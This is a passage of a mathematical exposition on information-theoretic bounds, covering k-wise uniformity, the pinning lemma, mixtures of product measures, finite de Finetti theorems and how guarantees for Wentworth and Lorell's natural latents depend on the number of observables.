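One can avoid tracking errors through a proof by replacing the actual distribution with a nearby one that satisfies all the premises exactly, then applying the exact implication to that distribution. The error this introduces depends on how far such a distribution is from the actual one.

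For the premises of a single Bayes net, the factor in KL divergence is 1 for any number of variables. This follows from the formula that Wentworth used for passing to a weaker graph. The divergence of P from any distribution Q that fits the graph is the graph's error plus a sum that is never negative. That sum is zero when Q has the same conditional distributions as P, so the nearest distribution that fits the graph is P's own factorization along it, and P's divergence from that factorization is exactly the graph's error.

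In total variation distance, the factorization can be a much worse approximation than another distribution with the same independences. The thousand lamps in the earlier example share a circuit that fails on one day in a thousand. Under their factorization along the graph with no arrows, each lamp fails independently on one day in a thousand. At least one lamp would then be off on 63% of days, so the total variation distance from the real lamps is 0.63. Lamps that are always on are also independent, and their total variation distance from the real lamps is only 0.001. But the KL divergence from the real lamps to these always-on lamps is infinite, because they have zero probability of being off and the real lamps are sometimes off.

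### When every few bits look uniform

Some sets of premises don't correspond to any single graph, so there is no factorization to use. A standard example is k-wise uniformity, which requires every group of k bits among n to be distributed like k independent fair coin tosses. A uniformly random n-bit string with an even number of ones satisfies this for every k up to n − 1, but a string in which two bits are always equal violates it for every k ≥ 2.

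We can measure how nearly the property holds by the bias of each set of bits, which is the probability that the set contains an even number of ones minus the probability that it contains an odd number. For a pair, this is the probability that the two bits agree minus the probability that they differ. A distribution is k-wise uniform exactly when every set of between 1 and k bits has zero bias. If each of these biases is instead at most ε in absolute value, how far can the distribution be, in total variation distance, from the nearest k-wise uniform one?

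For k = 1 the distance is at most ε, however many bits there are. To cancel all n biases at once, we mix the original distribution with a second one in which the bits are independent and biased the opposite way. The second distribution needs a weight of about ε.

Pairs are harder because their biases constrain one another. If bit A usually differs from both B and C, then B and C must often agree. Among n bits, the average bias over all pairs cannot be below −1/(n − 1). If every pair has a bias of +ε, a distribution mixed in to cancel these biases can therefore offset each one only slightly, so it must make up roughly nε of the mixture.

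Alon, Goldreich and Mansour (2003) gave a general bound by correcting the bias of each set separately. Mixing in a random string that has an odd number of ones in a set, and is otherwise unrestricted, cancels a positive bias of that set and only dilutes the biases of other sets. The amount needed, relative to the original distribution, equals the size of the bias, so the total over all sets of at most k bits is at most about n^k × ε.

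O'Donnell and Zhao (2018) lowered this to a constant times n^(k/2) × ε, where the constant depends only on k. The saving comes from correcting all the sets together. Let b(S) be the bias of a set S, and let m be the smallest amount of a correcting distribution that cancels every bias. Finding m is a linear program, and its dual has a useful form. Let χ_S be 1 for a string with an even number of ones in S and −1 for the others. Then m is the largest possible value of

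−Σ b(S) q(S)

over all choices of weights q(S) for which the function q = Σ q(S) χ_S is never above 1. The rest takes three steps:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m is at most √(Σ b(S)²) × √(Σ q(S)²). The second root is the root-mean-square size of the function q over all strings.
2. The function q averages to zero and never exceeds 1, so its positive part averages at most 1 and its mean absolute value is at most 2.
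3. Each χ_S depends on at most k bits, which prevents q from being concentrated on very few strings. By a result known as hypercontractivity, its root-mean-square size is at most eᵏ times its mean absolute value.

Together these give m ≤ 2eᵏ √(Σ b(S)²). There are at most about n^k sets, each contributing at most ε² to the sum, so the square root is at most about n^(k/2) × ε. The distance to the nearest k-wise uniform distribution is at most m.

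O'Donnell and Zhao also proved that this growth is unavoidable for every even k. An example with a random string of 5,000 bits shows this for pairs. The string has 2,500 ones with probability ½, 2,450 with probability ¼, and 2,550 with probability ¼, and all strings with the same number of ones are equally likely. Every pair of bits is then exactly uniform, because the squared difference between the numbers of ones and zeros averages 5,000, as it does for independent fair tosses.

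Raising the probability of the unequal strings from 50% to 75% gives every pair of bits a bias of only 0.0001, so two bits agree 50.005% of the time. The new distribution is at total variation distance 0.25 from the first version, and no other pairwise uniform distribution is closer to it. The squared difference averages 7,500 in the new distribution and 5,000 in any pairwise uniform one. Because it never exceeds 10,000 in the new distribution, moving a fraction t of the probability lowers the average by at most 10,000t. Lowering it by 2,500 therefore requires t to be at least 0.25. For n bits with pairwise bias ε, the same construction gives a distance of (n − 1)ε/2.

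Much of the apparent 2,500-fold amplification, from biases of 0.0001 to a distance of 0.25, comes from comparing a distance with a cap on each bias. Each pair shares only about 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ bits, but there are 12.5 million pairs, so their errors sum to 0.090 bits. This equals 0.0625 nats, which is the square of 0.25.

The bound on m generalizes this. Measured in nats, the KL divergence of a group of bits from uniform is at least half the square of the group's bias. The squared distance to the nearest k-wise uniform distribution is therefore at most 8e²ᵏ times the sum of these divergences over all groups of at most k bits. The constant is large, about 440 for pairs, but it doesn't depend on n.

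## Can a few variables explain most of the dependence among many?

Most of the bounds so far cover every variable in a system, or a total over all of them, and many of these bounds must grow with n. A weaker guarantee that covers only typical variables avoids this growth and can even improve as n increases.

In the hidden-coin example from an earlier section, a few variables explain most of the dependence. The n bits are noisy copies of one coin toss, and any two of them share 0.32 bits of information. Seeing ten of them almost reveals how the coin landed. After that, any two of the others share at most 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 bits of information on average, however large n is. Something similar is true of every distribution.

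### Conditioning on random variables

Draw k + 1 different variables at random. Call the first one Y and the others V₁,…,Vₖ, in the order in which they were drawn. The chain rule splits the information that Y shares with the others into k terms:

I(Y;V₁…Vₖ) = I(Y;V₁) + I(Y;V₂|V₁) + … + I(Y;Vₖ|V₁…Vₖ₋₁)

The left-hand side is at most the entropy of Y, which is at most log₂ q if each variable has q possible values. Averaged over the random draw, each term on the right is the information that two randomly chosen variables share given t other randomly chosen variables, where t runs from 0 to k − 1. These k averages sum to at most log₂ q, so at least one is at most (log₂ q)/k.

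So for some t below k, after conditioning on t randomly chosen variables, two other randomly chosen variables share at most (log₂ q)/k bits of information on average. If each variable is a single bit and k = 100, this bound is 0.01 bits, regardless of n. If each variable is a word from a vocabulary of 50,000, k must be about 1,560 to give the same bound.

*Approximating CSPs with Global Cardinality Constraints Using SDP Hierarchies* (Raghavendra and Tan, 2011) proves the result in this form, with a slightly different constant. The result is now known as the pinning lemma, because conditioning pins some variables to their values. *Estimating Random Variables from Random Sparse Observations* (Montanari, 2007) had already proved a version in which each variable is revealed independently with probability θ. As θ rises, the remaining entropy falls more and more slowly. The rate of this slowdown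 equals the information shared by each pair, summed over all pairs, so that sum can't stay large over a wide range of θ.

One of Montanari's applications is group testing, where a laboratory tests pooled samples from several people. The results make people's infection statuses dependent, since a positive pool means somebody in it is infected. Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of being infected, and we learn the true status of a random fraction θ of them. The mutual information between two random people's statuses is then at most 0.000016 bits, averaged over θ from 0 to 1%, whichever pools the laboratory chose.

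The lemma guarantees only that some t below k works. *Conditioning and covariance on caterpillars* (Allen and O'Donnell, 2014) uses parity to show that t can't be fixed in advance. If 100 random bits have an even number of ones, any two are independent given 97 or fewer of the others, but given all 98 others, their mutual information is one bit. Choosing t at random between 0 and k − 1 works on average, because the bound applies to the average of the k terms.

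### When typical pairs are enough

Raghavendra and Tan needed the lemma for a problem in which only averages matter: dividing the nodes of a network into two equal sets with as many links as possible between them. Their algorithm first solves an easier problem, whose solution gives a distribution for every small group of nodes. There may be no joint distribution for the whole network that agrees with all of these, but the lemma still applies because its proof involves at most k + 1 variables at a time.

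After conditioning, the algorithm assigns nodes to the two sides at random, keeping typical pairs nearly uncorrelated. The variance of the fraction of nodes on one side equals the average covariance over all pairs, so it is small even if a few pairs are strongly dependent. The two sides therefore come out nearly equal in size and need only a small correction. The method raised the guaranteed number of links between the sides from 70% of the best possible to 85%.

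The same reasoning applies to any average. If random pairs of bits in a very large system have at most 0.0001 bits of mutual information on average, the fraction of ones has a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points.

But the total correlation can be large even when a typical pair of variables is nearly independent. The earlier system of 500 separate pairs of copies has a total correlation of 500 bits if each variable is a fair bit. Two variables chosen at random share only 0.001 bits of information on average, even before any conditioning, because they are rarely copies of each other. Conditioning on 100 randomly chosen variables leaves about 405 of the copied pairs untouched, so about 405 bits of total correlation remain. The lemma also doesn't show whether a particular pair is nearly independent.

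Dependence among many variables can be even larger without appearing in any pair of them. In a Reed–Solomon code with 1,000 symbols of 10 bits each, where any 500 symbols are independent and determine the rest, the total correlation is 5,000 bits. Given any 498 symbols, any two of the others are exactly independent, but the conditional total correlation of the remaining 502 is still 5,000 bits.

### How many variables does it take?

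Allen and O'Donnell measure dependence between bits, written as +1 and −1, by their covariance, which is at most the square root of twice the shared information. Conditioning on some number of variables up to about 2/ε² is therefore enough to bring the average absolute covariance below ε. For ε = 0.1, that limit is about 200 variables.

Together with Yuan Zhou, they conjectured that conditioning on a constant times 1/ε variables would be enough. The hidden coin example supports this. Let ρ be the covariance of each bit with the coin. The covariance between two bits is then ρ² times the coin's remaining variance. If ρ² is below ε, no conditioning is needed, and if it is larger, somewhat more than 1/ε bits are enough to work out how the coin landed.

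Jain, Koehler and Risteski (2018), in *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding*, refuted the conjecture with a physics model, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Each pair of variables interacts with a random strength and sign, and the sign determines whether the two tend to agree or differ. For arbitrarily large t, there are systems of this kind in which the average covariance stays above a constant times 1/√t after conditioning on any t variables. The number of variables needed therefore grows as 1/ε², even if they are chosen carefully instead of at random.

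An average covariance of C/√t also requires an average of at least C²/(2t) bits of shared information, by the inequality between covariance and information. So no version of the lemma can guarantee a bound in bits that falls faster than in proportion to 1/k for every distribution.

The number of variables to condition on does not always have to depend on the alphabet size. *Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding* (2026) uses a version of the result for numerical variables, in which the average covariance falls to ε times the average variance after conditioning on a number of variables that depends only on ε. The paper extends this to heavy-tailed variables, whose variance may be infinite. GPT found one of the paper's proofs, which clips extreme values so that the variance-based version applies.

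### Larger random groups

The same argument works for m random variables at a time. Let hᵤ be the average entropy of a random variable given u other random variables. It starts at no more than log₂ q and never rises as u grows. *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT* (2026) uses the chain rule to write the average total correlation of m random variables, given u others, as

(hᵤ − hᵤ) + (hᵤ − hᵤ₊₁) + … + (hᵤ − hᵤ₊ₘ₋₁)

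Now average over u from 0 to k − 1. In the term hᵤ − hᵤ₊ₛ, nearly everything cancels, and at most s × (log₂ q)/k remains. Adding up the terms for s from 0 to m − 1 gives

average total correlation ≤ (m(m − 1)/2) × (log₂ q)/k

For m = 2 this is the original lemma. For ten bits to have a total correlation of at most 0.01 bits, k has to be 4,500. *A Birthday Repetition Theorem and Complexity of Approximating Dense CSPs* (2016) has a similar bound with m² in place of m(m − 1)/2. That bound improved on an earlier one by Yoshida and Zhou, which had a factor of 3ᵐ.

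Since k can be as large as n − m + 1, a larger system allows a better guarantee. In a system of a million bits, the bound is 0.005 bits for random groups of 100, 0.5 bits for groups of 1,000, and 50 bits for groups of 10,000. The bound is useful only for groups much smaller than √n.

*Parallel Sampling via Counting* (Anari, Gao and Rubinstein, 2024) uses a relative of the lemma to draw samples faster. The usual method draws one variable at a time, each given all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. The paper's algorithm puts the variables in random order and guesses all the remaining ones at once from the values already settled. It then checks in parallel whether the one-at-a-time method would have drawn the same values, and keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch.

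A mismatch is likely only where the most recent variables change the prediction. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the prediction for the i-th variable given all the earlier ones and the prediction made without the latest θ − 1 of them. The expected sum of dᵢ² is at most (θ − 1)/2 × ln q. For bits (q = 2) and θ = 100, this bound is about 34, even with a million variables.

A rough calculation gives the number of rounds. If the squared distances add up to about θ, the distances add up to at most about √(nθ), which limits the number of mismatches caused by ignoring recent variables. Advancing θ variables at a time takes another n/θ rounds. The two numbers are about equal when θ is about n^(1/3), and the total is then about n^(2/3) rounds, which matches the theorem up to logarithmic factors. For a million variables, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds instead of a million. The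 number of queries is still proportional to n, but most of them run at the same time. The algorithm checks every guess, so the sample is exact, and unusual variables only add rounds.

Anari and colleagues also prove that some distributions need about n^(1/3) rounds. Their example hides parity constraints in randomly chosen groups of bits, each with a different number of constraints. An algorithm can discover the groups only one at a time, starting with the most constrained. The schedules of Chen and colleagues need far fewer steps when either the total correlation or the dual total correlation is small, although the factor of log n in their number of steps is unavoidable for some information curves.

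### Mixtures of nearly independent parts

Dual total correlation is the part of the joint entropy shared by two or more variables. In *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, Tim Austin proves that when it is small, the joint distribution of all n variables is close to a mixture of distributions in which the variables are independent.

One direction is easy. Suppose that the variables are exactly independent given some explaining variable Y. Conditioning on Y as well can only lower the entropy of each Xᵢ given the rest, and once Y is known the rest add nothing. So

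DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | the rest) ≤ H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ|Y) = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y)

A mixture of r product distributions therefore has a dual total correlation of at most log₂ r. The hidden coin is a mixture of two, so its dual total correlation is at most 1 bit for any n, although its total correlation grows by about half a bit with each additional variable.

Austin's theorem gives a converse. Let D be the dual total correlation in nats and let δ be the cube root of D/n. Then the distribution is a mixture of components whose variables are nearly independent. They can be made exactly independent by changing, on average, less than a fraction 2δ of them. Knowing which component a sample came from gives at most D nats of information about the variables.

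The guarantee improves as n grows if D stays fixed. For D = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the fraction is at most 18% for a thousand variables, 1.8% for a million and 0.18% for a billion. There is no improvement when D grows in proportion to n. For example, the chain whose neighbouring bits match with probability 0.55 has about 0.005 nats of dual total correlation per variable at any length, so the fraction is at most 34% however long the chain is. Marton's limit, which uses total correlation, already gave 5% for that chain without any mixture.

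The proof resembles that of the conditioning lemma:

1. Put the variables in random order. The dual total correlation is the sum of n terms, each of which is the information that one variable shares with all the later ones given the earlier ones.
2. Fewer than D/δ² of these terms can exceed δ² on average. So there is a set S of at most D/δ² variables such that, given S, a random remaining variable shares at most δ² nats with all the other remaining variables together.
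3. The premises' errors in the joint independence rule add up to the total correlation plus the dual total correlation. Given S, the total correlation is therefore at most δ² nats per remaining variable.
4. By Marton's theorem, making the remaining variables independent requires changing at most a fraction δ/√2 of them on average.

The second step uses the assumption about D. It limits what a random variable shares with all the others, whereas the conditioning lemma limits only what it shares with one other variable. For the Reed–Solomon code above, D is half the combined entropy of the symbols, and the limit on the size of S is larger than the whole system.

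If each variable has at most q values, the values of S can serve as labels for the components. There are then at most q to the power D/δ² components, regardless of n, and the average fraction to be changed is below δ. This bound can be much larger than necessary. For the hidden coin and δ = 0.1, the proof allows S to contain 69 bits, which gives 2⁶⁹ components. Nine bits would be enough, and the actual distribution has two components. In another version of the theorem, the number of components depends on neither n nor q, but grows exponentially with D.

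Like the mediation condition for natural latents, these results involve a variable that makes the others independent, but that variable need not be recoverable from a single observable. Small dual total correlation also doesn't correspond exactly to being a simple mixture. Changing only the last bit of a parity system makes all the bits independent, yet the original system's dual total correlation is n − 1 bits, the largest possible. For large alphabets, Austin also cites distributions with dual total correlation of order n that no reasonably simple mixture of nearly independent components can represent.

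### When the order of the variables doesn't matter

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The marks on balls drawn one by one from a shuffled urn are exchangeable, and so are tosses of a coin of unknown bias. In an exchangeable system, all groups of the same size have the same joint distribution, so a guarantee for random groups of a given size holds for every group of that size.

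De Finetti's theorem says that any infinite exchangeable sequence of bits is a mixture of independent coin tosses, meaning that the bits are independent given the coin's bias, which may itself be random. Finite exchangeable sequences need not have this form. For example, two bits that are equally likely to be 01 or 10 are exchangeable, but they never match, whereas two independent tosses of the same coin have a positive chance of matching whatever its bias.

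Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that de Finetti's theorem still holds approximately for k of n exchangeable variables when k is small compared with n. To explain the dependence, they use the number of times each value occurs among all n variables. Given these counts, the k variables behave like draws without replacement from an urn with n balls. Draws with replacement would be independent, and the two kinds of draws differ only if some ball comes up twice. In k draws with replacement, the probability of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2n). The total variation distance between the joint distribution of the k variables and a mixture of independent draws is therefore at most k(k − 1)/(2n), however many values each variable can take.

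If the balls have only c colours, drawing the same ball twice is hard to notice because other balls have the same colour. The distance is then at most ck/n, which is smaller than the bound for any number of colours when k is large and c is small.

Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review the corresponding bounds for KL divergence and prove one for arbitrary alphabets. For a million exchangeable variables, the four bounds are:

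| Group size k | Total variation, any alphabet | Total variation, single bits | KL divergence, any alphabet | KL divergence, single bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00002 | 0.000065 bits | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ bits |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.0071 bits | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ bits |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.72 bits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ bits |
| 10,000 | None | 0.02 | 72 bits | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ bits |

An urn of n different balls shows that the bounds for any alphabet cannot be much better. Draws without replacement never repeat a ball, but 1,000 independent draws from a million balls have a 39% chance of a repeat. No mixture of independent draws comes closer than that to the distribution of draws without replacement.

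Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, get a bound from the chain rule alone. They condition on some of the other variables instead of the urn's composition, and the result is the bound for random groups from above, with its largest possible number of conditioning terms:

KL divergence from a mixture of independent draws ≤ k(k − 1)/(2(n − k + 1)) × log₂ q

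For 1,000 out of a million bits, this bound is 0.5 bits, far above the 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ bits in the table. The urn argument is stronger there because it uses the exact composition of the whole system. But the chain-rule argument largely works even without exchangeability. The same bound then holds on average for random groups of k variables, although the independent draws in the mixture may have different distributions.

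Trotter and Winkler drop the exchangeability assumption in another way. They show that, for any alphabet size, group size k and tolerance, every sufficiently long sequence of random variables contains k variables whose joint distribution is within that tolerance of a mixture of independent and identically distributed draws. The guarantee covers only the k chosen variables, not the rest of the sequence.

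## How do the guarantees for natural latents depend on the number of observables?

In the previous section's mixtures, a variable makes many others nearly independent. A natural latent must do this too, but it must also be recoverable from different parts of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem connects these two requirements. If a latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁,…,Xₙ, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

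Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. The chunks are independent given the pressure and temperature, so these two numbers can serve as Λ. Either chunk is enough to determine whether the temperature is above 50 °C, so that fact can serve as Λ′, which Λ determines. Λ may contain unnecessary information, such as the result of an unrelated die roll or the complete microscopic state of one chunk, but it can't omit information that both chunks contain.

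A natural latent meets both conditions, so every mediator determines it. This applies to two agents who make the same predictions about the observables. If one agent uses a natural latent and the other agent's latent is a mediator, the mediator determines the natural latent. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. The agents' predictions have to match exactly, because a tiny mixture can change a natural latent almost completely, as an earlier section showed.

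When the conditions hold only approximately, the strength of the guarantee depends on which form of redundancy holds. With 1,000 observables and the same cap on each error, the each-one redundancy in the 2025 paper gives a guarantee about 1,000 times stronger than the leave-one-out redundancy in the 2023 post.

### When one observable is enough

For each-one redundancy, the theorem is a case of the inequality behind the earlier proof that a variable is constant. For any two observables, it gives

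H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Λ) + H(Λ′|Xᵢ) + H(Λ′|Xⱼ)

The other n − 2 observables don't appear, so the bound is dimension-free.

The mediation term can even shrink as n grows. The mediation error ε_med is the total correlation of the observables given Λ. By the chain rule it is a sum of n − 1 terms, one for each observable after X₁, and the term for Xᵢ is at least I(X₁;Xᵢ|Λ). So X₁ must have some partner with which it shares at most ε_med/(n − 1) bits given Λ. If every redundancy error is at most ε_red, then

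H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med/(n − 1) + 2ε_red

In the earlier coin example, Λ′ is the median of the first of two batches of flips, and the published bound of ε_med + 2ε_red is about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to lower this to 0.058 bits, the uncertainty about the median given the second batch. The inequality for pairs gives this bound directly, because the first batch determines its own median, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero. The uncertainty being bounded is actually about 0.041 bits. With 1,000 batches instead of two, the guarantee would still be 0.058 bits.

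Using all the observables together removes nearly half of the redundancy term. The tool for this is a lemma from the same paper. If X determines Y to within ε bits, one can attach an extra copy of Y to X in any graph that contains X, and the error of the graph rises by at most ε. Start with the mediation graph, in which Λ has an arrow to every observable, and attach a copy of Λ′ to each observable. The error of the new graph is at most ε_med plus the sum of the n redundancy errors. The graph requires the n copies of Λ′ to be independent given Λ. But they are all the same variable, so their total correlation given Λ is n − 1 times H(Λ′|Λ). Therefore

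H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (ε_med + sum of the redundancy errors)/(n − 1)

For two observables, this bound is the inequality for pairs. As the number of observables grows, the bound approaches the average redundancy error per observable. If ε_med and every redundancy error are 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.03 bits for two observables and just over 0.01 bits for 1,000.

The remark quoted in the opening section, that the bound "scales with the number n of observables", therefore need not apply to each-one redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell make this remark about 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. A single roll gives little information about the bias, so the die fails each-one redundancy badly. They check that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000, which is leave-one-out redundancy.

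### When all but one are needed

For each observable Xᵢ, the error in leave-one-out redundancy is I(Λ′;Xᵢ|the rest), the information that Xᵢ adds about Λ′ once all the other observables are known. The conclusion is that Λ′ and the observables are approximately independent given Λ, with error I(Λ′;X|Λ), where X stands for all the observables. If Λ′ is a function of the observables, this error equals H(Λ′|Λ).

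This form of the theorem needs a third assumption, that Λ and Λ′ are independent given X. Without it, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the observables are independent fair bits, Λ is an unrelated coin toss, and Λ′ records whether that toss matches X₁. Λ mediates exactly, and the observables carry no information about Λ′, so dropping one of them makes no difference. But given Λ, X₁ determines Λ′, so the conclusion fails by one bit. Each-one redundancy rules this case out because no observable here determines Λ′ on its own.

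Wentworth and Lorell satisfy the assumption by resampling. They replace a latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given all the observables, made independently of everything else. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, so the error in neither condition increases. The resampling in the later dispute used only one observable and could increase the error.

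They call their bound for n observables "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size". A short calculation shows where the growth comes from. Writing out the entropies gives

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = DTC(X|Λ) − DTC(X|Λ,Λ′) + Σ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|the rest, Λ)

where DTC is the dual total correlation. The second term only lowers the total. Under the third assumption, each term of the sum is at most the corresponding redundancy error, because

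I(Λ′;Xᵢ|the rest, Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;XᵢΛ|the rest) = I(Λ′;Xᵢ|the rest) + I(Λ′;Λ|X)

and the last term is zero. So

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ DTC(X|Λ) + sum of the redundancy errors

If the third assumption fails by ε₃ bits, the bound rises by nε₃, since the last term appears once for each observable.

The bound includes the sum of the redundancy errors with a coefficient of 1, so if each error is at most ε, together they contribute at most nε. The mediation error ε_med is a total correlation, but the bound uses the dual total correlation, which can be up to n − 1 times as large by Han's inequalities. In the worst case, the bound is therefore (n − 1)ε_med plus the sum of the redundancy errors.

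Neither term can be dropped, as we can see by letting Λ be a constant and Λ′ a complete copy of the observables. The conclusion's error is then the joint entropy H(X), the redundancy errors are H(Xᵢ|the rest), and the bound holds with equality by the definition of dual total correlation. Two choices of observables put the whole error in one term or the other:

| Observables | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Error of the conclusion |
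|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.001 | 0 | 0.0114 bits | 11.4 bits |
| 1,001 random bits with an even number of ones | 1 bit | 0 | 1,000 bits |

The second row is a serious problem for the idea that approximate natural latents are nearly unique. The copy of all the bits, which contains 1,000 bits of information, satisfies both conditions exactly, since the bits are independent given the copy and any 1,000 of them reveal the last. The constant latent, which contains no information, satisfies redundancy exactly and mediation to within 1 bit, or 0.001 bits per observable.

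The ratio does not improve when the errors are small. Suppose that with probability 1/1,000 the bits are random with even parity, and otherwise they are all zero. Let Λ record which case holds. The mediation error falls to 0.001 bits, but the conclusion's error is 1 bit, still 1,000 times as large.

Always requiring each-one redundancy would be stricter than a guarantee of translation needs. For two observables, Wentworth and Lorell prove the converse that a latent must be natural if every possible mediator determines it. X₁ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, since nothing in X₁ varies once it is known, so X₁ must determine the latent, and so must X₂. With three or more observables, X₁ alone usually does not make the others independent, but all the observables except one do, because only one is then left to vary. The converse for n observables therefore gives leave-one-out redundancy, which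 a latent can satisfy without being recoverable from any single observable.

### Between one observable and all but one

Many latents lie between these extremes. A few hundred die rolls may be enough for a good estimate of the bias when one roll is not. Suppose that it takes k of the n observables to recover Λ′, and let r be the average of H(Λ′|a group of k observables) over all groups of that size. The same guarantee then takes a general form, worked out here:

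H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (k × ε_med + n × r)/(n − k)

To prove it, let hₖ be the average entropy of a group of k observables given Λ, and gₖ the average entropy given both Λ and Λ′. The difference hₖ − gₖ is the information that a group has about Λ′ given Λ, which is at least H(Λ′|Λ) − r. By Han's inequalities, the entropy per observable never rises as groups get larger. So h₁ is at least hₖ/k, and gₖ/k is at least gₙ/n. This gives

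ε_med = nh₁ − hₙ ≥ (n/k)hₖ − hₙ ≥ (n/k)(hₖ − gₖ) − (hₙ − gₙ) ≥ (n/k)(H(Λ′|Λ) − r) − H(Λ′|Λ)

and solving for H(Λ′|Λ) gives the bound. When k = 1, it is the bound for each-one redundancy. When k = n − 1, its factors are the n − 1 and n of the leave-one-out case. With 1,000 observables the factors are:

| Observables needed to recover Λ′ | Factor on the mediation error | Factor on r |
|---|---|---|
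| 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 |
| 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 990 | 99 | 100 |
| 999 | 999 | 1,000 |

The factors depend on the fraction of the observables needed to recover the latent. If 90% are needed, the factors are 9 and 10 whether there are ten observables or ten million. The factors grow with n only when the number of observables that can be lost without preventing recovery stays fixed.

None of these factors can be lower. In a Reed–Solomon code, any k symbols are independent and determine all n. If Λ is constant and Λ′ is the whole codeword, r is zero, the mediation error is (n − k) log₂ q, and the conclusion's error is k log₂ q, which equals the bound. For the second factor, replace the code with independent bits of entropy h each. The mediation error is zero, r is (n − k)h, and the conclusion's error is nh, which again equals the bound.

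The formula also holds for latents that the observables don't fully determine, if the third assumption from the leave-one-out case holds. I(Λ′;X|Λ) then replaces H(Λ′|Λ), and r becomes the average information that the remaining observables add about Λ′ once a group of k is known.

### Two halves of a thousand rolls

Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 die rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. The theorem for two observables then applies, with factors of 1 and 2. Merging observables never increases the mediation error, because the mutual information between two groups given Λ is at most the total correlation of all their members given Λ. The redundancy condition becomes easier to meet than each-one redundancy but harder than leave-one-out redundancy, since the latent must be recoverable from each half alone.

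The hidden coin from an earlier section shows how much splitting the observables into two halves can help. Each of 100 bits copies a fair coin toss, with a 10% chance of error. Let Λ′ be the toss. A single copy leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so the each-one bound is 0.474 bits for any exact mediator, almost half of the toss's 1 bit of entropy. Fifty copies together leave less than 10⁻¹¹ bits of uncertainty, so the two halves give a guarantee below 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits.

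Grouping can also help when a latent easily passes the leave-one-out test. Suppose we toss a coin 1,001 times, with a uniform prior over its bias, and let Λ′ record which side came up more often. Any 1,000 of the tosses determine Λ′ unless they are tied, which happens with probability 1/1,001. The remaining toss is then equally likely to go either way, so each leave-one-out error is 1/1,001 bits. But the errors sum to 1 bit, the whole entropy of Λ′, so the bound is useless. A longer series of tosses doesn't help because the sum stays at 1 bit.

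Two halves do far better:

| Number of tosses | Bound from single tosses | Bound from two halves | Actual uncertainty given the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 bit | 0.082 bits | 0.041 bits |
| 10,001 | 1 bit | 0.026 bits | 0.013 bits |
| 1,000,001 | 1 bit | 0.0026 bits | 0.0013 bits |

Smaller blocks give weaker bounds. For 1,001 tosses, leaving out one block at a time gives a bound of about 0.14 bits with ten blocks and 0.41 bits with a hundred.

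For the full bias of a die, by contrast, treating 1,000 rolls as separate observables gives a better guarantee than grouping them into two halves. Let Λ be the true bias and Λ′ the resampled one, drawn from the distribution of the bias given all the rolls. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, and doubling the number of rolls reduces the uncertainty about each by a factor of √2, or half a bit. Each half of the rolls therefore adds about 2.5 bits to the information about the bias from the other half, so the guarantee from two halves is about 5 bits. Each single roll adds about 0.0036 bits to the information from the other 999, for a total of 3.6 bits.

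The actual error I(Λ′;X|Λ) is about 2.5 bits, so neither guarantee is far off. The error is large because Λ′ reflects random deviations in the 1,000 rolls that the true bias does not contain. It is nearly 700 times the leave-one-out error of a single roll. More rolls don't reduce it, since they only move the disagreement to later decimal places.

Wentworth and Lorell expect much better bounds for the die when its rolls are split into two halves, but whether this holds depends on how precisely the latent specifies the bias. Estimates from the two halves agree well on a coarse feature, such as which side is favoured, but will always differ in the last digits that the data can resolve.

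The 2023 post has a more extreme example of the same difficulty, in which the exact frequencies of the six faces in the 1,000 rolls replace the resampled bias. These frequencies and any 999 of the rolls determine the remaining roll, so the leave-one-out error of each roll rises from 0.0036 bits to the roll's full entropy given the others, which is about 2.6 bits if the die is nearly fair. Mediation also fails, because once the totals are fixed, a six on one roll makes sixes on the others less likely. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in applying natural latents tend to involve this kind of small uncertainty.

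### Finding a split in text or in an environment

A split of the observables is useful for a latent only if both sides contain enough information to recover it. Every way of splitting die rolls in half is equally good because the rolls are interchangeable, unlike the words in a text or the regions of an environment.

In the test data for *Elementary Condensation*, each sample has eight tokens and seven hidden yes-or-no concepts. One concept affects all eight tokens, two affect four tokens each (1–4 and 5–8), and four affect one adjacent pair each. If we split the sample in the middle, only the first concept affects tokens on both sides, but if we separate the odd-numbered tokens from the even-numbered ones, all seven do.

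Another experiment in the post gives the language model GPT-2 small a list of five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared concept is the identity of the repeated word, which appears only in positions 1 and 6. A split works only if it separates these two positions, in which case each side determines the concept exactly. Leave-one-out redundancy holds without any split. Each-one redundancy fails because positions 2 to 5 carry almost no information about the first word.

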